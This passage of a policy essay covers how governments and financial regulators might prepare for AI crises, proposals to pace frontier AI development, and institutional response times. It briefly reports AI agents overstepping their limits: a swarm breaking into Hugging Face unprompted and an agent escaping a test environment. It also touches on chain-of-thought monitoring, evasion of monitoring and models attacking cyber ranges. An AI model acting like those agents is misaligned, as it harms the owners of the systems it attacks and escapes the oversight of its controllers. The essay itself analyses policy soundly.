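Together, these proposals suggest requirements for each of the five capacities, and a way to check each requirement in practice.

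| Capacity | What an institution needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A duty on firms to report incidents and near misses, a body that receives the reports, and a register of which essential services depend on which AI suppliers | In an exercise, officials identify every affected firm within hours |
| Understanding | Technical staff with enough access to models to test companies' claims themselves | Staff reach their own conclusions about a model before its use becomes widespread |
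| Legal authority | A named lead institution for each type of crisis, with limited powers over the relevant AI companies and agents | Lawyers can identify the power behind every step of a rehearsed response |
| Acting in time | Agreed triggers, prepared response plans, and working contacts with companies and foreign counterparts | An unannounced drill measures the time from first warning to action |
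| Recovering | Fallbacks that work without the affected AI, and a routine for changing rules after an incident | Firms run essential services on the fallback at normal volume |

Existing law may already meet some of these needs. The legal row is the hardest to judge from outside because a broad power may or may not cover AI agents. Breeden has said the Bank of England's frameworks were not built with them in mind.

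### How prepared countries are

Many national indices measure how well a country can use AI. One, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures 188 governments' capacity to implement it, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead assesses how prepared 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, are for AI's risks, excluding those from military AI.

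Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public information, and used the answers to grade it on 22 indicators. The indicators fall into six groups:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring and response
- accountability, including responsibility for AI agents and supply chains
- international cooperation and capacity building

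On the assessment's five-grade scale, from S (highest) to D, an S or A indicates relatively stable arrangements. About two thirds of the countries reached that level for setting standards and for monitoring risks, compared with around 40% for emergency response, a quarter for incident reporting and a fifth for deployment control. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises, both of which an international version of Mehta's system would need.

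These grades mix written policy with evidence of action. The assessors say that adopting a rule does not count as implementing it, but their criteria require much more action for some indicators than for others. A country can earn an A for standard-setting with published standards, membership of an international committee and a plan for further work. It can earn an A for deployment control only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, which excludes any country that never needed to do so. Part of the gap between the strongest and weakest capacities may therefore come from the grading criteria.

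Even the stricter criteria measure only whether officials acted, not how quickly or how well. The assessment also counts only rules that specifically address or mention AI. This excludes general cybersecurity law and puts countries that rely on technology-neutral regulation at a disadvantage. The results are useful for finding missing channels and powers, but much less useful for predicting how any of the 24 governments would perform in an emergency.

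### The cost of preparing for the wrong future

Skilled officials are scarce, and training them for a crisis that never comes takes them away from other work. Forethought answers that governments would lose little from much of this preparation if it proved unnecessary, and compares it to home insurance. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should start with capabilities that help in many scenarios.

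Their "no-regret" label is too strong. Every scenario in their library is a severe AI crisis or a turning point that could lead to one, so a high score means that a capability helps in many such crises, not that one will happen. When the team compared the library with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030, only about 14% of the scenarios fitted the one called "Slow Burn". A planner who expects that world has much less reason to follow the rankings.

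Preparations are better judged by whether they would also help with ordinary problems, as technical staff and working fallbacks would. The power to cut off a deployed AI model has far fewer uses, so it makes sense to draft that power and rehearse its use now without building a large agency around it.

Governments could also tie the more expensive steps to an agreed signal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would be hard to measure, and AI companies would hold most of the data, so governments have another reason to settle reporting duties early.

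### The abuse of emergency powers

A body that can inspect AI companies and restrict their models could also spy on them, demand secret access to their systems, or punish companies that fall out of favour with the government. Mehta calls this a first-class limitation of any design with a central coordinator. The purpose of such a body can also change quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI safety and turned the government's AI testing institute towards standards and innovation. A future government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily and use it for a very different purpose.

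Mengesha and colleagues overlook a related problem. Their raters judge each capability as if a government acting in good faith would use it, yet one of their four types of crisis is concentration of power, where the government itself may be the threat. A government can still use their scores with some caution by choosing a rule that admits only capabilities with no serious harm to third parties.

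Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how the coordinator may use reports, and a ban on collecting model weights or user data. An oversight board would include companies and civil society, and courts could review major decisions. The coordinator's mandate would expire unless legislators renewed it. But a court may take months to review an order that shut down a service in minutes. For urgent orders, the most dependable limit is one that takes effect automatically, such as a rule that each order lapses after a few days unless a separate body extends it.

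People can agree on such limits more easily before anyone knows who will hold the powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that almost everyone in the United States might now accept rules to stop a small group from taking complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist. The argument for drafting emergency powers before a crisis therefore applies at least as strongly to the limits on them.

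## The case for pacing AI development, and the case for preparing reforms to follow a crisis

Governments need to have trained examiners, supplier registers and limits on emergency powers in place before an emergency, but they may not create them in time. Some analysts therefore want AI companies to slow down so that everyone else has longer to adapt. Others doubt that rival companies and countries will agree to slow down until something goes badly wrong, so they want governments to draft reforms in advance and have them ready to pass when that happens.

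### The companies' proposals

People outside the AI industry were calling for a pause as early as 2023. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can show this, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

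OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) may become relative to people. They would limit even AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

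The limits would rise in steps. Companies would agree on a capability threshold, and none would pass it before showing that its safeguards were good enough. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers now monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If new models stopped writing reasoning that people could follow, a company at the threshold would have to find another way to monitor them before going further. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

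They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because a limit cannot constrain anyone until it has a number. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. But it made that decision alone, and no outside body set the conditions for resuming.

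The proposal would also help institutions less than it might seem to. Its conditions concern whether AI companies can monitor their own models, so a company could meet those conditions while central banks and courts remained unprepared. A limit on new capabilities would not slow the spread of existing ones. Even if capability stayed at its December 2026 level, banks could keep handing work to AI agents, and criminals could keep using the models they already have.

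### Perplexity

A shared limit needs a shared measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives the words that actually appear in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

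(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the text is two words long, and a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16. We take the square root because there are two words, which gives 1/4, and the reciprocal of that is the perplexity, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

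*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures, which are logarithms of this kind. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity falls only from about 2.7 to 2.0 between GPT-3.5 and the next expected leap.

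A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the simplest alternative, a limit on the computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on it becomes looser every year. A perplexity limit covers those gains because it applies to the trained model. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anyone who set the limit at 0.70 instead of 0.72 would therefore be guessing which abilities the difference allowed.

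### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, arguing that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, summarised in Japanese in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

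The most serious problem is that loss captures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a worse capability score. The blogger thezvi similarly reads OpenAI's figures as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would not have prevented most of the progress between the two models.

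Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Ivanov modelled the capability scores of 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore have cut the pace of progress by about half at most, though the uncertainty is wide and the leading companies' closed models may behave differently. Ivanov notes that slowing progress by half might even be the right amount.

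The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies can shift a model's measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Companies also calculate loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves are falling but can't tell which model is ahead. To apply a common limit, one evaluator would have to test every company's models on the same unpublished text.

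The third drawback is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. If they shifted their effort that way, the limit would also slow progress by less than Ivanov estimates.

Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. These measures are more closely related to the dangers than perplexity is, but they are harder for an outsider to check. Most of them depend on a company's internal records, whereas an evaluator with access to a pretrained model could measure its perplexity directly.

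### A halt by treaty

One group of researchers outside the AI companies has proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can continue without grave risks. People could keep using current, safe AI. The agreement would cap the number of calculations in a training run, and inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Because better methods would let developers do more within the cap, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. That ban would probably be the hardest part to verify, since a few people can test an idea with far fewer chips than it takes to train a leading model.

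*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposed treaty would include the most important of those states, so this objection depends on whether inspectors could catch China cheating. Amodei's other reason, that AI's benefits are large, counts against any delay, but more strongly against an indefinite one.

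A less drastic option is to limit only the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why such a limit needs a careful definition of the work it covers. Companies would try to relabel their work to escape the limit. Counting all their work as capabilities work would close that loophole but also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield would exempt some safety and product work, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

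### Monitoring and trust

Every version of pacing requires someone to inspect AI companies, and the international versions also require rival governments to trust the inspectors' reports. Institutions are thought to lack these abilities, so pacing can seem to assume that the problem it is meant to solve is already solved. This objection is weaker within one country than between countries.

Within a country, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Some banking regulators already place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has committed to the idea. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the independent evaluator METR of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, shows both the promise and the weakness of such access. METR could freely publish its main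 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. If a public supervisor had a legal right to see confidential evidence, the evidence would still be secret, but someone accountable to the public would have seen all of it.

The United States has not gone that far. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards with independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,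 questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A slowdown negotiated among the companies could protect the leaders' position, which is a good reason for governments to set the pace but has little bearing on whether the pace should be slower.

Monitoring between countries is harder. Inspectors would have to run a rival country's unreleased models to check a perplexity limit. Checking a computing limit would be less intrusive because they could begin with chips and data centres, but it would still need an agreement that neither power has signed. A country could also slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty. The time gained would be limited by its lead over others, and the best open models are only months behind in cyber skills.

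Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which a state would refrain from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The states would not need to trust one another, but they would need excellent intelligence, because a state could start a conflict by mistaking ordinary research for a bid for dominance, or could miss a real bid and so fail to deter it.

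### Reforms to follow a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that international agreement of this kind is close to impossible at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China will not accept inspections that expose its companies' models and training methods. Britain and the European Union worry about growth and American reactions, and many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about restricting it. International bodies lack enforcement powers and technical staff. Because governments' interests stand in the way, Wilkinson and colleagues do not expect better-designed summits to solve the problem.

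They think a crisis could change those interests, by making inaction cost more than cooperation and by weakening those who would normally block a deal. Their examples of such crises include AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross an agreed line. Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis both led to international rules on dangers that experts had long understood. Because a government has little time to think in such a moment, Wilkinson and colleagues want several things ready beforehand:

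- treaty texts in separate parts that countries can adopt quickly, including "red lines" for unacceptable uses or behaviour of AI
- crisis powers for AI security institutes, with the conditions for using those powers set in advance
- technical means of shutting down a model or distributing a fix
- direct contacts between rival governments and between their experts
- channels through which AI companies can share data with governments
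- plans for explaining a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong cause

Suppose an AI agent used by banks in several countries began sending payments to the wrong accounts. If governments had already drafted a treaty in separate parts, finance ministries could sign the part on reporting incidents and shutting down agents within days of the failure, and leave the dispute over military AI for later. Without a draft, they would have to negotiate definitions while the agent kept misdirecting payments.

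The deadlock may be less complete than it looked in March 2026. By November, Amodei had welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which is one of the direct contacts on the list. But a hotline does not restrict either country's AI, so it is weak evidence that they would accept binding limits.

### A crisis too large to learn from

Waiting for a crisis to prompt reform works only if societies can still govern themselves after the first serious one. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Governments might recover from that, but might not recover from an engineered pandemic or a small group using AI to seize power.

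A milder incident could serve as an early warning, but it may be too mild to change anyone's mind. Amodei worries that people will dismiss the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. Crisis-led reform therefore needs an event severe enough to overcome political resistance but limited enough to leave governments working, and nobody can plan for that. Some harms also arrive without any single event. If courts and journals slowly lost the ability to tell real evidence from fabrications, people might never agree that a crisis had begun.

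Wilkinson and colleagues' best answer to the objection is that they do not recommend waiting. Shutdown tools, trained staff and direct contacts could help contain the first crisis as well as prepare for the reforms after it. But they have to be in place and working before the crisis starts, because draft plans alone would not contain it. On these points their programme is much the same as rebuilding institutions in advance, and it competes for the same officials and money.

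### Laws made in haste

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have often produced bad rules, and warn that waiting for one without preparing may lead to a badly designed system. Legislators under pressure may blame the wrong cause, or ban the product in the headlines without fixing the underlying weakness. Drafting reforms in advance should reduce both dangers because it gives lawyers and engineers time to test and revise the text.

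Preparing reforms before a crisis carries a risk, because a government with a finished bill will be tempted to use it whether or not it fits, just as Britain entered the COVID-19 pandemic with plans built around influenza. AI companies can prepare drafts too, and they will probably have the best data and the most lawyers when a crisis comes. Governments can limit both problems by publishing their drafts now, so that opponents can criticize them before an emergency makes doing so look irresponsible. An expiry date would also make legislators vote again once they know what happened.

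## How long institutions take to respond, and whether shocks speed them up

Drafting reforms for use after a crisis makes sense only if crises make governments act faster. Response times to AI vary widely. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start writing rules, while one suspension of two AI models lasted 18 days. Finance is a good place to measure the delay because central banks and regulators publish dated records of their concerns and responses.

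### Nine years from monitoring to oversight

Britain's regime for critical third parties grew out of concern about cloud computing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the financial system's reliance on outside suppliers in 2017, with particular attention to cloud companies from 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that relying on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. The government announced its plan for the regime in 2022, and Parliament passed the law in 2023.

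Regulators then spent almost a year consulting on detailed rules. The regime took effect on 1 January 2025, but for 18 months it covered no suppliers because the Treasury had not named any. The Treasury announced the first four on 10 July 2026, in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Since 13 July, regulators have been able to demand information from companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, assess their resilience, and enforce rules on the services that matter most to finance.

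The lag is nine years counted from the first monitoring, five from the committee's conclusion, and 18 months from the new powers. Five years is the fairest figure for the whole process, since by 2021 the committee had identified both the problem and the remedy. The last 18 months are the most revealing because the law was no longer an obstacle.

Parliament does not debate or vote on designations. HM Treasury expected each one to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, with three months for the supplier to respond and three for a decision. Yet Breeden explained in the Bank's April 2026 letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that officials were still gathering evidence in December 2025. The committee could not understand why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers at its disposal".

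Shocks did not obviously speed up the UK's first designations of critical third parties. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and in October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services interrupted services at several British banks. Both were warnings about relying on shared suppliers, but the designations came two years after the first and nine months after the second. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) notes that they followed a January report in which the Treasury Committee had asked for them by the end of the year. The report may have made the Treasury act sooner, though officials were already working on the evidence when it came out.

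The committee had asked for the major AI providers to be designated as well as the cloud companies, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists only the four cloud and technology suppliers. Regulators can change which of a designated supplier's services they treat as important, so they could probably bring an AI model sold through one of these clouds under oversight fairly easily. A developer that supplied banks directly would need its own designation, which the Treasury could now complete in about six months because it would not need another Act.

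### How far AI moved in 18 months

In a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change*, Breeden compared AI's pace with that of central banks (Breeden, 2026). The length of software task that the latest models could complete had once doubled about every seven months, but by 2024 it was doubling about every four. At the faster pace, it would have doubled 4.5 times, growing roughly 23-fold, in the eighteen months that the Treasury held its new powers without using them.

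The figures come from METR, which calls its measure the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, which can be written as:

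p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1, the agent would succeed at an eight-hour task with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

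In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a plausible range from under 3 hours to over 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of one hour. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR therefore included much longer tasks in its next major update, on 20 November, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

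The 23-fold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January estimates give very different results for the 558 days between the start of the UK regime and the first designations:

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 558 days | Growth in task length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4.3 | 19-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 6.3 | 77-fold |

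These calculations also assume that the trends METR measured in January 2026 continued until July. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could move any single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

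A 23-fold increase also does not mean that the tasks became 23 times harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

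### Why task length is a poor guide to lawmaking

A 50% horizon is too unreliable for many jobs. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) observed that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. In the title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

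A regulator could not judge how dangerous a model is from task length alone, even if task length were measured perfectly. A model that finds a serious flaw in banking software in ten minutes could do more damage than one that spends a week building a website. The damage also depends on who can use the model and how quickly banks fix the flaw.

The case for a new law is even less directly tied to how capable AI models are. The Treasury decides whether a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system by considering how essential its services are, and how many and what kinds of firms depend on them. An old fraud-detection model could meet that test if eight large banks shared it, though the most capable model in the world would not if no bank used it.

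The comparison is more useful for judging whether officials' evidence is still current. If the Treasury took six months to decide on a designation, task length would grow almost threefold in that time if it doubled every four months. A report on what a supplier's model can do could be badly out of date before the Treasury acted on it, even though the number of banks using the model might have changed very little.

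### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal centered on duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers worked out most of the rules for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then reached a deal on the Act in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to apply in stages.

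The rules for general-purpose models were added later but took effect before the original core. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission gained these powers more than five years after the proposal, but less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

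Most high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. If the new date holds, a duty the Commission proposed in 2021 will start to apply more than six and a half years later.

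ChatGPT probably sped up the rules for general-purpose models by making them politically urgent. Those rules were also easier to put into effect because they cover few developers, while the high-risk duties apply to employers, schools, banks and many others. The difference in timing is therefore only partly evidence that a shock makes lawmakers act faster.

The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, which is some evidence against the Centre for Future Generations' expectation that the Act would be difficult to amend. But postponing a duty requires much less of companies and officials than creating one does, so the EU has yet to show that it could tighten the Act as quickly.

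### Ninety days at the Bank of England

The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened its inquiry into AI in finance on 3 February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). In the letter of 1 April, Breeden rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach.

The letter lists a lot of work under way. The Bank and the FCA were about to run their fourth two-yearly survey of AI use. They had set up a group of outside experts in May 2025, and an industry taskforce had published guidance and two severe cyberattack scenarios. The Bank had also met with banks and insurers, and its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The Bank was therefore paying attention, and the charge was unfair if it meant otherwise. It was fairer as a criticism of the Bank's lack of action, because most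 of this work was gathering information or giving advice.

The Treasury Committee had also called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden agreed that such exercises were valuable but did not commit to a separate one. The Bank was instead exploring AI scenarios to inform its broader tests and working to include AI in cyber and operational exercises.

Within days of the letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute described a step change in AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly set out practical steps for financial firms to prepare. On 30 June, 90 days after the letter, Breeden told a central banking conference in Portugal that the advances had surprised the Bank, and that authorities should expect more surprises.

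The April letter had defended the existing regulatory frameworks, but in this speech Breeden said they had not been built for autonomous agents. Breeden added that a person could not realistically check everything such agents do, and that finance might need better rules for governance and accountability. The Reuters journalist Seers called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

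Seers also reported that the Bank had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation, but this goes further than the speech, in which Breeden raised possible measures as questions and announced no new rules. The change had also partly begun with the April letter, which warned that the risks might grow quickly. The passage about frameworks concerned payments and trading, while the surprise in the spring was about cyberattacks. The surprise probably made the Bank more willing to voice doubts it already had.

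Still, 90 days is quick. It is less time than task length takes to double at the four-month rate, and no disaster had to happen first. A senior official can change position in one speech, whereas a new rule requires evidence, consultation and often a vote in Parliament.

### The reforms after 2008

The global financial crisis shows how fast governments can move under extreme pressure. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, G20 leaders agreed on an action plan that November and set up the Financial Stability Board the following April. They saved time by enlarging an existing group, the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7, a smaller group of rich countries, had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis.

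American regulators were almost as fast at a much harder task. In May 2009, less than eight months after Lehman's collapse, they published stress test results for the country's 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise more capital. They acted without a new law because they already supervised these companies and the government had money available to support any that could not raise enough from investors.

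New powers took much longer. The main American reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. That December, international regulators published tougher capital rules, known as Basel III, but phased in the main requirements between 2013 and 2019. Britain gave its Financial Policy Committee legal powers in 2013. Its largest banks did not have to separate everyday banking from riskier business until 2019, more than ten years after the crisis.

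If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 45-fold in 22 months, the time it took to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. The comparison is rough because the weaknesses the Act addressed were already familiar, while AI's may keep changing. But it suggests that even a legislature acting with unusual urgency would be writing rules for models that companies had already replaced.

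The reforms made banks hold more capital, but they did not give British regulators direct oversight of the cloud companies that banks came to depend on. The committee that identified this problem in 2021 was created in response to the crisis. Crisis reforms can therefore help with later problems if they create a body with a broad remit, even when their detailed rules address the crisis that prompted them.

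### Words, powers and tested ability

An institution's official statement, new power and successful response to an emergency can be years apart, so measuring its response time only to the earliest of them makes it look faster than it is.

| Case | Change in words | Change in powers | Tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Warning in 2021 | Rules from 2025, first suppliers from July 2026 | Too new to judge |
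| EU AI Act | Proposal in 2021 | Powers over general-purpose models from August 2026, most high-risk duties from December 2027 | Too new to judge |
| Bank of England on AI agents | Speech in June 2026 | None announced in the speech | Simulations at an early stage |
| Reforms after 2008 | Action plan in November 2008 | From 2010 to 2019 | Mixed results in 2020 and 2023 |

The post-2008 reforms have had serious tests. When the COVID-19 pandemic hit markets in March 2020, large banks stayed strong enough to keep lending, though governments and central banks gave borrowers and markets enormous support. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, Swiss authorities set aside the plan for an orderly wind-down that the reforms required. They contained the crisis largely by improvising, using emergency legislation and public guarantees to arrange a takeover by the rival bank UBS.

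Shocks seem to speed up official statements most. They can also speed up the use of powers that officials already hold, as in the 2009 stress tests, but they do much less to shorten the years it takes to write new rules and put them into effect. Serious emergencies are rare, so authorities could wait a decade to find out whether a new power works unless they rehearse using it. The severity of the shock also matters. The CrowdStrike failure and the Amazon outage caused real disruption, but neither put British officials under nearly as much pressure as American regulators faced in 2009.

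### What response times would support each view

The view that existing institutions can cope would gain support if authorities regularly used general powers on AI within months, before any serious damage, rather than only giving quick speeches. The Bank's 90-day change of tone lends the view some support, but the Treasury's 18 months without a designation weaken it. Slow adoption would make long delays more tolerable, because bank supervisors care about how fast banks hand important work to AI. Seers cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, although Breeden said trading firms mostly kept them to lower-risk tasks such as research.

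Rebuilding in advance would seem justified if institutions with prepared powers and trained staff responded much faster than those without them. The critical third parties regime is a fairly clean test of this. If the Treasury designates an AI developer within about six months of a recommendation, the years spent creating the regime will have made the response to a new problem much faster. If designation takes another 18 months, the main obstacle was something other than legal authority, and more legislation will not remove that obstacle.

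The strongest evidence for pacing AI would be cases in which regulators had the power, the staff and an agreed plan, and harm still spread before they could act. Long delays alone are not enough, because some, like the Treasury's, come from choices that officials could change without slowing AI.

Preparing for a crisis makes most sense if serious reform rarely happens without one and if reforms made after a crisis work. The years after 2008 support the first condition and give mixed support to the second. Lawmakers passed both the AI Act and the UK regime without a catastrophe, which is evidence against the idea that reform must wait for one. Both were slow, however. A fair comparison with crisis reforms would measure the time from the first clear warning to the first successful use for both, including the years in which officials knew about a danger and waited.

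## Whether the financial system can withstand AI-enabled cyberattacks

Slow lawmaking does less harm where technology-neutral rules already apply, as they do to cyberattacks on banks in Britain and the EU. It is less clear whether banks can meet those rules by using known defences faster or need a kind of protection that finance does not yet have.

Two official papers from 2026 seem to conflict. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* described a structural increase in systemic cyber risk "for which no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists". In September, Crisanto and colleagues concluded that established defences are still the right ones.

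### What AI models can do to a test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A model is given access to the network and a goal, and has to work out how to reach the goal on its own. An attack on the range called The Last Ones takes 32 steps, which the ESRB estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Models released in late 2025 completed an average of about 11 of the 32 steps (34%).

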